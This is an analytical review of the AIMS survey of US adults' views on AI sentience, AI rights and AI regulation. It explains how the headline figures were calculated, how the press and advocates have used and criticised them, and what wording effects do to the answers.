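# How the AIMS survey data of Janet Pauketat and colleagues have been used and criticised

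## What did AIMS ask, and how are its best-known figures calculated?

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is a recurring survey of US adults' views on artificial intelligence, especially AI that might be able to feel. The questions cover whether AI systems have minds, how people should treat them, how threatening they are, and whether to ban some of them. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, has run the survey since 2021. Janet Pauketat, a research fellow at the institute when the first data came out, leads the work and is first author of its main reports. Her regular co-authors are Ali Ladak and institute co-founder Jacy Reese Anthis. Jamie Harris helped design the first questionnaire.

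AIMS is best known for three results: one US adult in five thinks some AI is already sentient, 38% support legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% support a ban on developing it. The first figure is a share of the whole sample, while the other two exclude respondents who chose "no opinion".

### Four waves, two questionnaires

| Wave | Fieldwork | Respondents | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main 2021 | November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 86 questions |
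| Main 2023 | April–May 2023 | 1,169 | the same questions |
| Supplement 2023 | May–July 2023 | 1,099 | 111 questions, most of them different |
| Main 2024 | November–December 2024 | 1,099 | the main questionnaire again |

The main questionnaire is meant to track change, so the team kept its wording nearly fixed and mostly avoided naming particular AI products. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) note in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, which covers the first three waves, that the 2021 round came about seven months before the Google engineer Blake Lemoine made headlines by arguing that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. It also came a year before ChatGPT. The Supplement let the team ask about issues that had arisen since, such as large language models, trust in AI companies and a pause on AI development. Pauketat and Anthis produced the Supplement without Ladak, according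 to the notes to the public dataset by Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*.

The 2024 wave did not appear in print until February 2026, when *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared it with a separate sample of 1,510 people from Prolific, a platform that recruits participants for studies. Main 2024 and the Supplement both have 1,099 respondents, so a citation that gives only "N = 1,099" does not identify the wave.

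### What respondents saw

The team showed respondents a short set of definitions at the start of the survey, and again at the top of every page that used one of the terms. Sentience meant being able to have "positive and negative experiences", such as happiness or suffering. Robots/AIs were "intelligent entities built by humans", such as robots, virtual copies of human brains and computer programs that solve problems. They could exist now or in the future, "with or without a physical body". This definition is so broad that someone who answers a question about "robots/AIs" may have in mind a warehouse robot, a chatbot or an uploaded brain from a film. In the Supplement, the team also defined large language models as algorithms that learn from massive datasets to recognise, summarise and generate text.

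The team left other terms undefined, partly to spare respondents effort and partly to limit the influence of its own wording. Anthis and colleagues accept that people may have interpreted the same terms differently. Respondents also may not have used the definitions shown at the top of a page.

Respondents answered in several formats, and the format decides what a published number means:

- For most statements about policy and morality, people chose one of six answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with a separate "no opinion" option at the end.
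- Whether any existing AI is sentient, and whether AI ever could be, were questions with the answers yes, no and not sure.
- Sliding scales covered the mental capacities of current AIs (0 to 100) and moral concern for eleven kinds of AI, from companion robots to video game characters (1 to 5).
- For the date of sentient AI, people typed in a number of years, or a code for "already" or "never".

### Where "one in five" comes from

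Main 2023 contains two results close to one in five. When the team asked whether any robots/AIs that currently exist are sentient, 18.8% said yes, 42.2% no and 39.0% not sure. These figures are from the later version of *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), prepared for the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. The first preprint has 24.2% for "no", which must be a misprint, since the three answers would then total only 82%.

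The other result comes from the question that begins "If you had to guess, how many years from now", to which 20.0% answered "already" and 10.0% answered "never". This question had no "not sure" option, which may be why slightly more people committed to an answer.

The Supplement is probably a third source. In the institute's 2023 announcement, parts of which the technology news site IT Brief UK carried, 20% of respondents said that some AIs are already sentient, 37% were not sure and 43% said they are not. Those figures do not match the yes/no question in Main 2023, where the results round to 19%, 39% and 42%, and they cannot come from a question without a "not sure" answer. The team repeated the yes/no question in the Supplement, which would explain the difference. This is an inference from the published numbers. It makes little difference to the size of the figure, but it affects which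 sample and wording to cite.

The share is half as large for ChatGPT. According to the same announcement, 10% answered yes, 37% not sure and 53% no to a question that the team asked only in the Supplement. "One in five" is therefore the wrong number for what Americans think of today's chatbots, because the question behind it let respondents think of any machine they liked.

The share who believe sentient AI already exists has changed little across the main waves. It was 18.06% in 2021, according to Pauketat (2022), *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, and 17% in Main 2024, when 45% said no and 38% were not sure.

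The "already" answers also affect another often-repeated result, that the median American expects sentient AI in five years. The team calculated this figure by counting "already" as zero years and excluding people who said "never". Among people who expected sentient AI at some point in the future, the median was ten years.

According to a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023), respondents in 2023 typed 0 for "already" and -1 for "never". The codes were reversed in 2021, and the team swapped them while cleaning the data. A hurried respondent in 2021 who typed 0 to mean "now" would therefore have been counted as answering "never". Nobody has published an estimate of how often this happened, if it did, but the possibility is a reason to treat the 2021 answers to this question with a little more care than the rest.

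### What happens to "no opinion"

For the agree/disagree statements, the team adds up "somewhat agree", "agree" and "strongly agree" and divides by the number of people who expressed a view. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) state this rule in a footnote and again under the table of results in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, their report on the first wave. Writers who quote the figures tend to leave the rule out. The abstract of the 2024 paper by Anthis and colleagues says "38% support legal rights" without this qualifier, though they later describe the 37.7% as a share "of those who expressed an opinion".

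The 37.7% agreement figure for legal rights in 2023 excludes respondents who chose "no opinion". Pauketat reported that 14.49% chose "no opinion" on the legal rights statement in 2021. If the same share did so in 2023, about 32% of the whole sample agreed. Using the 2021 average for the group of items that includes legal rights, 18.29%, gives a less precise estimate of about 31%.

She gave the same information for three other statements. The last column below is arithmetic from her 2021 numbers.

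| Statement (Main 2021) | Agreement as published | "No opinion" | Agreement among all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a global ban on developing sentience in AI | 57.7% | 16.9% | 48.0% |
| Support legal rights for sentient AI | 37.2% | 14.5% | 31.8% |
| AI welfare is one of the most important social issues | 30.3% | 11.9% | 26.7% |
| AI may be harmful to future generations | 69.2% | 9.5% | 62.6% |

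In 2021, a clear majority of respondents with an opinion on the ban supported it, but slightly less than half of all respondents did. Supporters still outnumbered opponents, who made up about 35% of the sample. Calling the supporters a "majority" is accurate only if the sentence also says that people without an opinion were excluded.

Leaving out people without a view is defensible, and the team was open about it, but it makes AIMS figures hard to compare, even with each other. "Not sure" answers stay in the total for the yes/no questions. If the team had excluded them, as it did "no opinion" answers, the share who think some existing AI is sentient would be 31% (18.8 out of 61) instead of 18.8%. Comparisons with other causes are also difficult. Only 3.98% of respondents had no opinion on the statements about the moral standing of animals, so an agreement figure for animals covers nearly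 everybody, while one for AI rights typically leaves out between a seventh and a fifth of the sample.

The team calculates the survey's indices differently. Each index is an average of several related items, and the team uses indices to track trends and compare groups of people. For agree/disagree items, it scores the three disagree answers from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 3 ("somewhat disagree") and the three agree answers from 5 ("somewhat agree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). It scores "no opinion" as 4.

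Suppose that, of ten people, six agree (6 points each), two disagree (2 points each) and two have no opinion. The published agreement would be 75%, six out of eight. The average on the seven-point scale would be 4.8 with the two undecided people counted at the midpoint of 4, and 5.0 without them. If more people had no opinion, the average that includes them would move towards 4, while the percentage could stay the same.

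Pauketat and colleagues raised this issue themselves in the 2021 report, where they call the midpoint rule "a researcher decision". They argue that dropping respondents without an opinion would reduce statistical power, and would bias the results if those respondents differ systematically from everyone else. The concern about bias applies equally to the percentages, which the team calculates without those respondents.

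### Surprising to whom?

The team often describes its findings as "surprisingly high". In the Sentience Institute's announcement of the 2023 results, Anthis said the researchers were "very surprised" by how much moral concern people had for AIs and how far people saw AIs as having minds. Before collecting the 2021 data, four researchers registered a range for nearly every question that they expected to contain the result 80% of the time. The team calls a result "surprisingly high" if it was above that range.

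By Pauketat's count in March 2022, 53 of 77 items (69%) fell inside the team's predicted ranges, 18 came out higher and 6 lower. Well-judged 80% ranges would have missed about 15 items, and these missed 24, so some of the misses reflect the team's overconfidence. The fact that 18 of the misses were high and only 6 were low is better evidence that the public differed from what the team expected. Anthis and colleagues later wrote that approximately 80% of the ranges contained the result, and they describe predictions for 82 questions instead of 77. The two accounts disagree, and the earlier one has the advantage of an exact count.

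For the agree/disagree items, the team compared the results with the predictions of only two of the four researchers, because the other two had assumed that "agreement" would exclude "somewhat agree".

Outside forecasters provide a second benchmark. In March 2022, before the results were public, the team put five questions to users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and between 30 and 47 people answered each one. The median forecasts were far below the published figures on three questions: 14.8% against 37.2% for legal rights, 24.4% against 57.7% for the ban on sentience, and 3.7% against 30.3% for AI welfare as one of the world's most important social issues.

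The forecasting questions, as Pauketat reproduces them, asked what percentage of US adults agreed, which a forecaster could easily take to mean all US adults. As shares of all respondents, the results for the three big underestimates were 32%, 48% and 27%, still far above the forecasts. Pauketat also lists the threat to future generations as underestimated, with a forecast of 65.7% and a result of 69.2%, but as a share of all respondents the result was 62.6%, slightly below the forecast.

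A "surprisingly high" average could still be low on the scale. On the 0-to-100 scale, the 2021 average was 34.3 for whether current AIs experience emotions and 33.7 for whether they have feelings. Both were above the team's predicted ranges but well below the midpoint of the scale. When Pauketat and colleagues used the phrase again in 2026, they were still comparing results with the predictions from 2021.

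## Who has cited the findings, and what for?

The survey team has used AIMS to argue that the public cares about the welfare of AI and wants AI regulated, often making both arguments in the same document. People have also used it in press coverage to argue that the public is confused about AI. Writers on AI welfare have cited public opinion too, though not always from AIMS.

### The 2023 press release

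The Sentience Institute's 2023 press release, *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, gave journalists the best-known figures. It opens with distrust of the industry, reporting that only 23% of US adults believe AI companies will put safety ahead of profits and 27% trust developers to stay in control of the AIs they create. It then covers support for slowdowns and bans, expected dates for advanced AI, and belief in sentient AI. The summary ends with moral concern, including the 71% who agree that sentient AIs "deserve to be treated with respect".

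These opening paragraphs contain almost none of the qualifications that the figures need.

| Figure in the opening paragraphs | What a reader also needs to know |
|---|---|
| 20% think some AIs are already sentient | 37% were not sure |
| 10% think ChatGPT is sentient | 37% were not sure |
| 69% support a ban on sentient AI, 38% support legal rights | Both shares leave out people with no opinion |
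| Median of two years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), five to sentient AI | Both medians leave out people who answered "never" |

The institute published the missing information elsewhere. For example, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, a summary of the same results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, states that the medians exclude people who answered "never". The release also gives the sample sizes and a margin of error of about three percentage points. That margin covers only chance differences in who was sampled, so it doesn't make up for the omissions in the table.

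The release describes support for AI welfare as surprisingly widespread, and the 38% in favour of legal rights was well above what forecasters expected. But about 62% of people with an opinion disagreed, and a journalist who read only the opening would miss this. The institute openly states its goal, "a better future for all sentient life", and the release links to its op-ed in The Hill, "We Need an AI Rights Movement". This goal may help explain why the release led with the support, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. That explanation is an inference from the release, not a criticism that an outside reviewer made of AIMS.

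The release quotes both Pauketat and Anthis, neither of whom treats the 20% as mistaken. Pauketat combines two of the arguments, saying that the public wants "more safety and caution" from the industry and is "not indifferent" to the interests of AIs. Anthis leaves open whether any current AI is sentient, but argues that merely considering the possibility is changing how people interact with machines.

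### From a belief to a mistake

A year later, in July 2024, the men's lifestyle site BroBible presented the same finding as bad news about the public. Drawing on a New Scientist report on the survey, it opened by saying that many Americans believe AI models are already "sentient, or self-aware, and that's a problem". It reported that one-fifth of respondents believe AI is already sentient, adding "(it isn't)", and that 30% believe AGIs already exist, adding "(they don't)".

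The BroBible story changes the meaning of both "sentience" and "AGI". In AIMS, sentience means having good and bad experiences, not self-awareness. The two are separate, since an animal might feel pain without having any concept of itself, and a program might keep track of its own state without feeling anything. BroBible explains AGI as AI that can perform any task a human can, but the Sentience Institute notes in its own discussion of the results that it gave respondents no definition of the term. Some of the 30% may have had something much less impressive in mind, such as a chatbot that can talk about any subject. Their answer could be right in that sense and still look foolish under BroBible's definition.

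The story of a deluded public also leaves out the large "not sure" group, who fit it less easily than people who say yes. Uncertainty was common from the start. When the team asked in 2021 whether AI could ever be sentient, 41.53% were uncertain, 34.82% said yes and 23.65% said no, according to the Sentience Institute.

BroBible describes "a survey of 3,500 people", which is the total for three separate samples. For a question the team asked only in the Supplement, the correct number is 1,099. Using the total makes little difference for the one-fifth figure, because the share was similar in each wave. The age of the data matters more, because the answers were already about a year old when the story appeared and the story gives only a range of dates, 2021 to 2023.

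The "mistake" reading has some support. Few experts thought that the AI systems of 2023 were sentient, and the institute noted that scientists and philosophers generally would not accept the claim about Google's LaMDA. Anthis, the only member of the team whom BroBible quotes, also gives explanations that fit this reading: people "perceive mind very readily in computers", and companies have an incentive to exaggerate how powerful their systems are. BroBible also reports the research paper's practical concern that people who think AI is sentient may put too much confidence in its judgements.

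But AIMS can show how many people hold the belief, not whether they are wrong. Its questions covered "robots/AIs" of any kind and did not require people to explain their answers. BroBible's story criticises the public, not the survey's methods.

The story includes the 63% who support banning smarter-than-human AI and the 69% who support banning sentient AI, but it does not mention legal rights or treating AIs with respect. A reader would learn that Americans are mistaken about sentient AI and afraid of it, but not that many think it would deserve some protection.

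### Writing on AI welfare

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most prominent arguments that AI companies should prepare for morally significant AI. It uses a different survey for its claim about public opinion, though AIMS would seem an obvious source. It argues from theories of consciousness and agency that there is a realistic possibility, in the near future, of AI that is conscious or "robustly agentic", meaning able to pursue goals in ways that might give it interests of its own. A footnote cites a survey by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming for the claim that most people would attribute some chance of consciousness to large language models. About two-thirds of the people in that survey did so, according to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024).

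AIMS could not easily have supported the same sentence. Even if every "not sure" answer about ChatGPT in the Supplement counts as "some chance", the total with the "yes" answers is 47%, just short of a majority. The two surveys asked different questions, so this is no reason to think either is wrong, but a writer cannot cite one in place of the other.

Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, writes that public scepticism about AI sentience "remains high", which sounds like the opposite of the "surprisingly high" belief in the institute's press release. The AIMS results fit both descriptions equally well. In Main 2023, 19% said yes, which is high compared with the views of most experts but less than half the share who said no.

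Caviola's reasons for running surveys now are modest, and they are a sensible guide to using AIMS. Attitudes will probably shift as the technology changes, and many people have not thought much about the subject, but early data can still provide a baseline. It matters whether 5% or 95% of people hold a view, even if the exact number later changes. Differences between groups may also last longer than the overall level. For instance, if political factions already disagree about AI rights, the issue is more likely to become politicised. For such rough comparisons, it hardly matters whether support for legal rights is 38% of people with an opinion or about 32% of everyone.

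Caviola also points out that people might believe AIs are sentient and still think they deserve little moral consideration, as many people think about animals. They might also think AIs deserve consideration but not care about the issue when they vote. The 38% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people would campaign for AI rights, accept higher prices for the sake of AI welfare or change their vote.

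Caviola's framework is also useful because it describes two ways society could go wrong. If people believe AI is sentient when it isn't, they may waste resources, resist safety measures or give autonomy to dangerous systems. They may also fail to recognise AI that is sentient, and so allow suffering on an enormous scale. BroBible's story concerns only the first error, while the institute's emphasis on welfare is easier to understand as a response to the second. Which error seems more urgent depends on how likely someone thinks sentient AI is, and opinion polls can't establish the actual likelihood.

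*Growing reports of conscious AI from chat interactions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for more research into "when and how AIs seem conscious to people". It cites the AIMS team's 2025 conference paper as an example, alongside work by Caviola, Jeff Sebo and Jonathan Birch, but uses no AIMS figures in that passage. AIMS is a slightly loose fit for this research because its strength is measuring how many people hold a belief. An experiment that varied a chatbot's features would be better for finding out which ones make it seem conscious.

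### The team's own research papers

The conference paper, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), first appeared as the preprint *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* in 2024. A reader who sees both titles in a reference list could easily take them for two studies.

Unlike most retellings, its abstract gives the year, 2023, for the one-in-five figure, the support for legal rights and the support for bans. It also draws a different lesson from the numbers. Written for researchers on human-computer interaction, the paper concludes that safe and beneficial AI requires an understanding of how humans perceive digital minds, as well as technical work. On this view, beliefs about sentience matter whether or not they are true, because they affect how people use the technology.

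Other papers by the team go beyond percentages and ask which kinds of people give which answers. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025), in *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, combined the main waves of 2021 and 2023, 2,401 people in all. Respondents had imagined a future in which sentient AI was widespread and made six forecasts about it:

- whether people would exploit AI labour
- whether they would treat AIs cruelly
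- whether they would use AIs as research subjects
- whether the welfare of AIs would be important
- whether people would advocate AI rights
- whether they would try to reduce AI unhappiness

On average, expectations were mixed. The researchers then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how each factor relates to an answer while holding the others constant. They included demographics, the year of the survey, perceived threat, support for AI policies and several psychological measures. How much mind people saw in AI, how inclined they were to anthropomorphise, and their political orientation had significant effects on all six forecasts. Techno-animism, roughly the belief that technology can have a spirit, had an effect on five.

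Unlike the "one in five" figure, this result suggests that forecasts about the treatment of AI depend partly on general habits of thought, not only on what people know about the technology. The word "effects" needs care, however. Each respondent answered the survey only once, so the regressions cannot establish whether the habits or the forecasts came first. Seeing minds in machines might lead people to expect a certain future, or some third trait might explain both.

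The paper's 2,401 respondents are the same people who answered the main survey in those two years, so the paper also does not independently confirm the conference paper's results. A literature review that cites both for the level of public concern would count many of the same answers twice.

An outside researcher could check much of this, because the Sentience Institute put the 2021 questionnaire, the program that ran it and the code for cleaning and weighting the data on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research materials. With the individual responses, anyone could recalculate the agreement figures with "no opinion" included. So far, the most visible reuse of the data has been by the team itself. Pauketat (2026) reports in *2025 End of Year Summary* that the team ran another wave and another supplement in 2025, so there will soon be more data to reanalyse.

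### The case for regulation

The team's most direct use of AIMS is a blog post of policy advice, which the Sentience Institute wrote around the end of 2023. The institute mainly concludes that advocates of AI safety can expect relative success with strong proposals. Its evidence includes 69% support for a six-month pause on AI development, 71% for public campaigns to slow it down, 63% for a ban on smarter-than-human AI and 64% for a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems. The institute infers that the public may be more open to disruptive policies than people commonly assume.

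These figures point the same way, but they are not all percentages of the same group. On the pace of development, 49% said it was too fast, 30% said it was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. If the team had excluded the uncertain respondents, as it excludes "no opinion" answers from the agree/disagree statements, "too fast" would have reached 60%. A reader who compares the 49% with the 71% support for slowdown campaigns could wrongly conclude that many people want to slow down a technology whose pace doesn't bother them.

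The answers on government regulation to slow AI varied with the question's wording. When the team asked about support, 71% were in favour, but when it asked about opposition, 37% were opposed, which would leave 63% in favour. The institute reports both numbers. Support is a majority either way, but anyone who quotes only the 71% is using the more favourable result.

In the post, the institute also argues that the public's short timelines are politically useful information, because policymakers should expect more support for legislation if people expect advanced AI within a few years. It contrasts the public's median estimate of two years until AGI with a Metaculus forecast of about nine years. It admits that this comparison is weakened by a difference in definitions, since Metaculus set specific criteria for AGI, whereas AIMS respondents had to decide for themselves what the term meant. Another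 Metaculus question, with a less demanding definition, produced a date in 2026, quite close to the public's answer.

According to BroBible, 30% of respondents thought AGI already existed, a further complication that the post does not discuss. If the team coded those answers as zero years, as it did for sentient AI, they lower the median considerably. The two-year figure would then partly reflect a belief about the present, making it a weaker guide to how quickly people expect things to change.

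The 2023 press release also claimed that distrust of AI companies "translates to" support for slowdowns and regulation. Bullock and colleagues examined that relationship in a 2025 paper, which also uses AIMS data. Pauketat summarises the main result as being that trust in government, the AI industry and AI systems, together with perceived risk, predicts support for both "soft" policies, such as slowing AI development, and "strong" ones, such as banning data centres or the development of sentient AI. "Predicts" is meant statistically, in that knowing someone's trust and sense of risk helps in guessing their views on policy. It does not follow that a company could reduce demand for regulation by winning people's trust.

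The Sentience Institute reports that most respondents supported regulation, even though they trusted government less than any other part of the AI ecosystem it asked about, including companies and engineers. The institute takes this as a sign of how strong the demand for regulation is. It could also mean that people were endorsing the goal of slowing AI without thinking much about who would enforce it.

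In its policy post, the institute is confident about regulation but cautious about some of the bans. It reports 71% support for a global ban on AI-enhanced humans and 72% for a ban on robot-human hybrids, but concedes that nobody knows what respondents had in mind. It suggests that the answers might reflect a general fear of advanced AI or a prejudice against minds made of unfamiliar materials, and it wants more research before anyone turns these results into policy.

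The same caution should apply to support for a ban on sentient AI, which the post puts at 69% in one place and 70% in another, with slightly different descriptions of the ban. People could support a ban for opposite reasons. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom the post cites, wants a moratorium until 2050 because artificial consciousness could create new forms of suffering. Someone who shares that worry supports the ban for the sake of the AIs, while others may support it because they think sentient machines sound dangerous or that sentience should belong to humans. The 69% figure includes all of these people, so on its own it cannot show that the public cares about AI welfare or that it fears AI.

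The policy post and the BroBible story also make very different assumptions about the respondents. The institute believes the public is "accurately detecting" the potential for long-term catastrophic risks, while BroBible presents the public as wrong about what AI already is. These views do not strictly conflict, because people can be right about a danger and wrong about the current state of the technology. But an advocate who dismisses the one in five as confused should explain why answers from the same surveys are a sound basis for bans.

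## Do respondents understand "sentience", and does the wording shape their answers?

Changes in wording and format move some AIMS answers by ten points or more. It is harder to establish whether respondents understood the central terms, because the team's published accounts describe no test of comprehension. Most of the doubts in this section come from the team itself or from its published numbers. The most detailed outside criticism concerns the institute's older survey on animal farming, which was the model for some AIMS questions.

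### Defined and undefined terms

The team removed people who failed an attention check halfway through the survey. This screens out people who click without reading, but a careful reader can still take "sentient" to mean clever or self-aware.

The definition of sentience also relies on "happiness" and "suffering", which respondents had to interpret for themselves. In the Supplement, the team asked what people should do "if a large language model develops the capacity to suffer". Anthis and colleagues report that 67.9% agreed that we must not cause unnecessary suffering, 56.9% that we must pay more attention to the models' welfare, and 50.4% that we must respect their personhood. The team defined none of these words. "Personhood" is probably the most ambiguous, since it could mean legal status, moral importance or just having a personality.

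"Moral circle" is another difficult term. Academics use it to mean the beings whose interests deserve moral concern. In 2021, 48% of people with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs belong in it. Pauketat and colleagues also say they left some terms undefined because those terms have a common shared meaning. This is believable for "welfare" but much less so for "moral circle". In the same report, they concede that the level of concern they found might partly reflect "a misunderstanding of the terminology", and they give both terms as examples.

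The phrase must have meant something to some respondents, though, because they rated AIs well below animals and the environment on whether each belongs in the moral circle, and random guessing would not produce that order. It's also unclear that confusion would raise support, because the plainer statement that sentient AIs deserve respect got much more agreement (75%).

Pauketat and colleagues suspect a similar problem with "consent". Support for banning the development of sentient AI was higher than support for banning the use of sentient AIs for labour "without their consent". They suggest that people may not think consent applies to AIs, in which case the lower figure is a poor measure of respondents' views on AI labour.

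### The same people, different answers

In Main 2023, the team asked about the future of sentient AI in three formats. When asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 38.2% of respondents said yes, 38.0% were not sure and 23.8% said no. When they had to estimate the likelihood of sentient AI within 100 years, their average answer was 64.1%. When they had to guess how many years it would take, only 10.0% answered "never".

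The first two results are consistent only if the "not sure" group gave fairly high likelihoods. If everyone who said yes gave a likelihood of 100% and everyone who said no gave 0%, the "not sure" group would have had to average about 68% to produce the overall figure. They may really have leaned towards yes, or people without a view may simply give fairly high numbers when asked for a number.

The "never" answers are harder to reconcile. The same people answered both questions, so, ignoring anyone who skipped one, about 14% of the sample must have ruled out sentient AI in one answer but given a date for it, or said that it already exists, in the other. Some of them may have typed an enormous number of years to mean "never".

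Anthis and colleagues warn that the answers are not directly comparable, partly because the question about years had no "not sure" option. They rightly see an advantage for research in asking about similar beliefs in several ways. But it also lets advocates choose between very different figures from the same respondents. One could report that only 38% of Americans think AI could ever be sentient, and another that nine in ten expect sentient AI or think it already exists.

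### Loaded words and yes-saying

In their 2021 report, Pauketat and colleagues ask whether the results reflect "actual public opinion or aspects of the survey design". They worry that people may have agreed with statements out of habit (acquiescence bias) or given the answers that seemed most respectable in a survey about morality. Words such as "torture", "blackmail" and "respect" might have encouraged this. The survey also probably implied that sentient AI was possible, which makes the questions awkward to answer for people who think otherwise.

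Their main reassurance is that respondents also agreed with less friendly statements, with 80% agreeing that AIs should be subservient to humans. This is decent evidence that people weren't just trying to look kind. It doesn't rule out acquiescence, because a habitual yes-sayer would agree both that AIs deserve respect and that they should be subservient. Agreement fell as low as 30% on some items, which is better evidence that the survey wasn't full of yes-sayers.

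The concern about "torture" looks justified. In the Supplement, 60.7% agreed that torturing robots/AIs is wrong, although the statement did not describe them as sentient. Only 46.2% agreed that physically damaging them without their consent is wrong. Torture normally requires a victim who can suffer, so the word may have led respondents to assume that the robots/AIs were sentient.

The team offered "no opinion" as an answer for people who think sentient AI is impossible. It preferred direct statements to hypothetical ones because it expected the meaning of a hypothetical to shift more over time. This choice could make many answers hard to interpret, since nearly a quarter of the Main 2023 sample said AI could never be sentient. If these people agreed that sentient AIs deserve legal rights, they may have meant that anything sentient deserves rights, while expecting no machine ever to qualify.

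### How much does the word "sentient" matter?

Ten statements appeared in both 2023 surveys, with "sentient robots/AIs" in the main survey and "robots/AIs" in the Supplement. Anthis and colleagues published the comparison, of which these are six examples:

| Statement | Agree, "robots/AIs" | Agree, "sentient robots/AIs" |
|---|---|---|
| Deserve to be treated with respect | 55.7% | 71.1% |
| Damaging them without their consent is wrong | 46.2% | 65.1% |
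| Re-programming them without their consent is wrong | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| Deserve to be included in the moral circle | 36.2% | 44.6% |
| Support granting them legal rights | 26.8% | 37.7% |
| Support campaigns against their exploitation | 53.0% | 55.8% |

Agreement with all ten statements was higher when the wording included "sentient", although the difference for the statement on exploitation was small enough that it could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues conclude that sentience is "a substantial driver of attitudes". The differences are also some of the best evidence that respondents noticed the word and understood it roughly as intended.

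However, the team compared two separate surveys, conducted a few weeks apart, rather than randomly assigning people to the two wordings. The Supplement also had more questions about the dangers of AI to humans. The ban questions were worded the same in both surveys, so their results suggest how much these differences could matter. Support for banning sentient AI was 61.5% in the main survey and 69.5% in the Supplement, while the gaps for AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids were about five points. If the Supplement made people warier of AI in general, it could also have lowered support for protecting AIs, and part of the apparent effect of "sentient" would then come from the surrounding questions. An experiment that randomly varied the word within one survey would show how much of the effect comes from the word itself.

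Even taken at face value, the legal rights result shows that much of the support doesn't depend on sentience, since agreement without the word was about 70% as high as with it. Some people may have assumed that any AI with rights would have to be sentient, and others may support rights for different reasons or have given the question little thought.

### Two reversed questions

The Supplement included a question from the polling company YouGov that presented the arguments for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Anthis and colleagues found 69.1% support, almost exactly YouGov's 69%. They then asked a version written from the point of view of critics of a pause, and support was only slightly lower, at 65.9%.

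This shows that support for a pause did not depend much on which side's arguments people read. It is weak evidence about acquiescence, because both versions asked whether people supported the pause, so someone inclined to say yes could say yes to both. If the same people saw both versions, they may also have wanted to be consistent. *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?* (Britton and Norwood, 2022) describes a general tendency for respondents to give similar answers to successive questions.

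The regulation question was a better test, because the team reversed the statement itself. 71% agreed that they supported regulation to slow AI, and 37% agreed that they opposed it. These add up to 108%, so some people must have agreed with both. Averaging the two versions gives support of about 67%, four points below the usual figure.

Subtracting the same four points from support for legal rights would leave about 34%, but this is only an illustration. The team published no reversed version of the legal rights statement, and people might agree more readily with statements about a subject they have never considered. Anthis and colleagues say they did not vary the framing systematically because the survey was already long.

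### The slaughterhouse precedent

Pauketat and colleagues say that the institute's survey on animal farming inspired their index of activism for sentient AI, which includes the legal rights statement. In the farming survey, 47.4% of US adults with an opinion supported a ban on slaughterhouses (Anthis, 2017, *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017*), a result that many people found hard to believe. In the same survey, 97.5% agreed that eating meat is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to choose.

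The result was stable. Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey*, found 49.1% support in 2021 among a new sample of 1,532 adults. The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Susan Murray got about 47% when they repeated the question in 2018. They then asked supporters whether they had known that slaughterhouses are where livestock become meat, and that they would not be able to eat meat without slaughterhouses. Of these supporters, 27.1% said no, and removing them left support at 34%.

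The think tank Rethink Priorities was still unconvinced, and its *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* points out that respondents could easily claim to have understood the question to avoid embarrassment. In 2022 Rethink Priorities ran new surveys that described the ban as a proposal by members of Congress, explained what slaughterhouses are and gave an argument on each side.

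| Survey | Support for banning slaughterhouses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First survey, question only (350 people) | 20.4% | 11.0–34.7% |
| First survey, also asked for reasons (350 people) | 7.9% | 4.3–14.0% |
| Second survey, also asked for reasons (2,698 people) | 15.7% | 13.0–18.8% |

By comparison, earlier surveys found support of about 39% to 43% when people without an opinion were counted. The first survey's intervals are too wide to show how much asking for reasons affected the answers, but all three results are far below the original result.

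Rethink Priorities uses this to distinguish two kinds of replication. Repeating the same question shows that it reliably produces the same answer, but a different method is needed to show that the answer means what researchers think it means. The distinction applies to AIMS, where the legal rights figure was almost the same in 2021 and 2023. That suggests the measurement is reliable, but it doesn't show that more than a third of Americans would back an actual law.

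The new surveys don't measure the "true" level of support either. Their argument in favour was the demanding one that killing animals is wrong, and the researchers accept that other arguments might have given different results. The researchers also recruited through Prolific, while the original survey used the research company Ipsos, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. Real votes are also hard to interpret. In November 2022, 48% of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, supported a ban on new slaughterhouses within city limits, but the campaign was about keeping slaughterhouses out of the neighbourhood rather than about animals.

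People can also sincerely support a rule that conflicts with their own behaviour, so inconsistency alone doesn't prove that an answer is worthless. Rethink Priorities mentions research on cage-free eggs, which found that many people voted to ban a product they bought. Anthis and colleagues argue similarly that attitudes are worth studying because many people vote for recycling mandates although few recycle before they have to.

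Rethink Priorities was criticising the farming survey, so applying its argument to AIMS is an inference, but the two cases are closely parallel. The Sentience Institute had used the farming results to suggest that advocates could succeed with stronger proposals, and it later drew much the same conclusion from AIMS about AI safety. The objection may apply even more strongly to AIMS, because Americans buy meat every week and have no comparable experience of sentient machines. A useful retest would describe a specific law, such as a right not to be deleted, state its drawbacks and present arguments on both sides.

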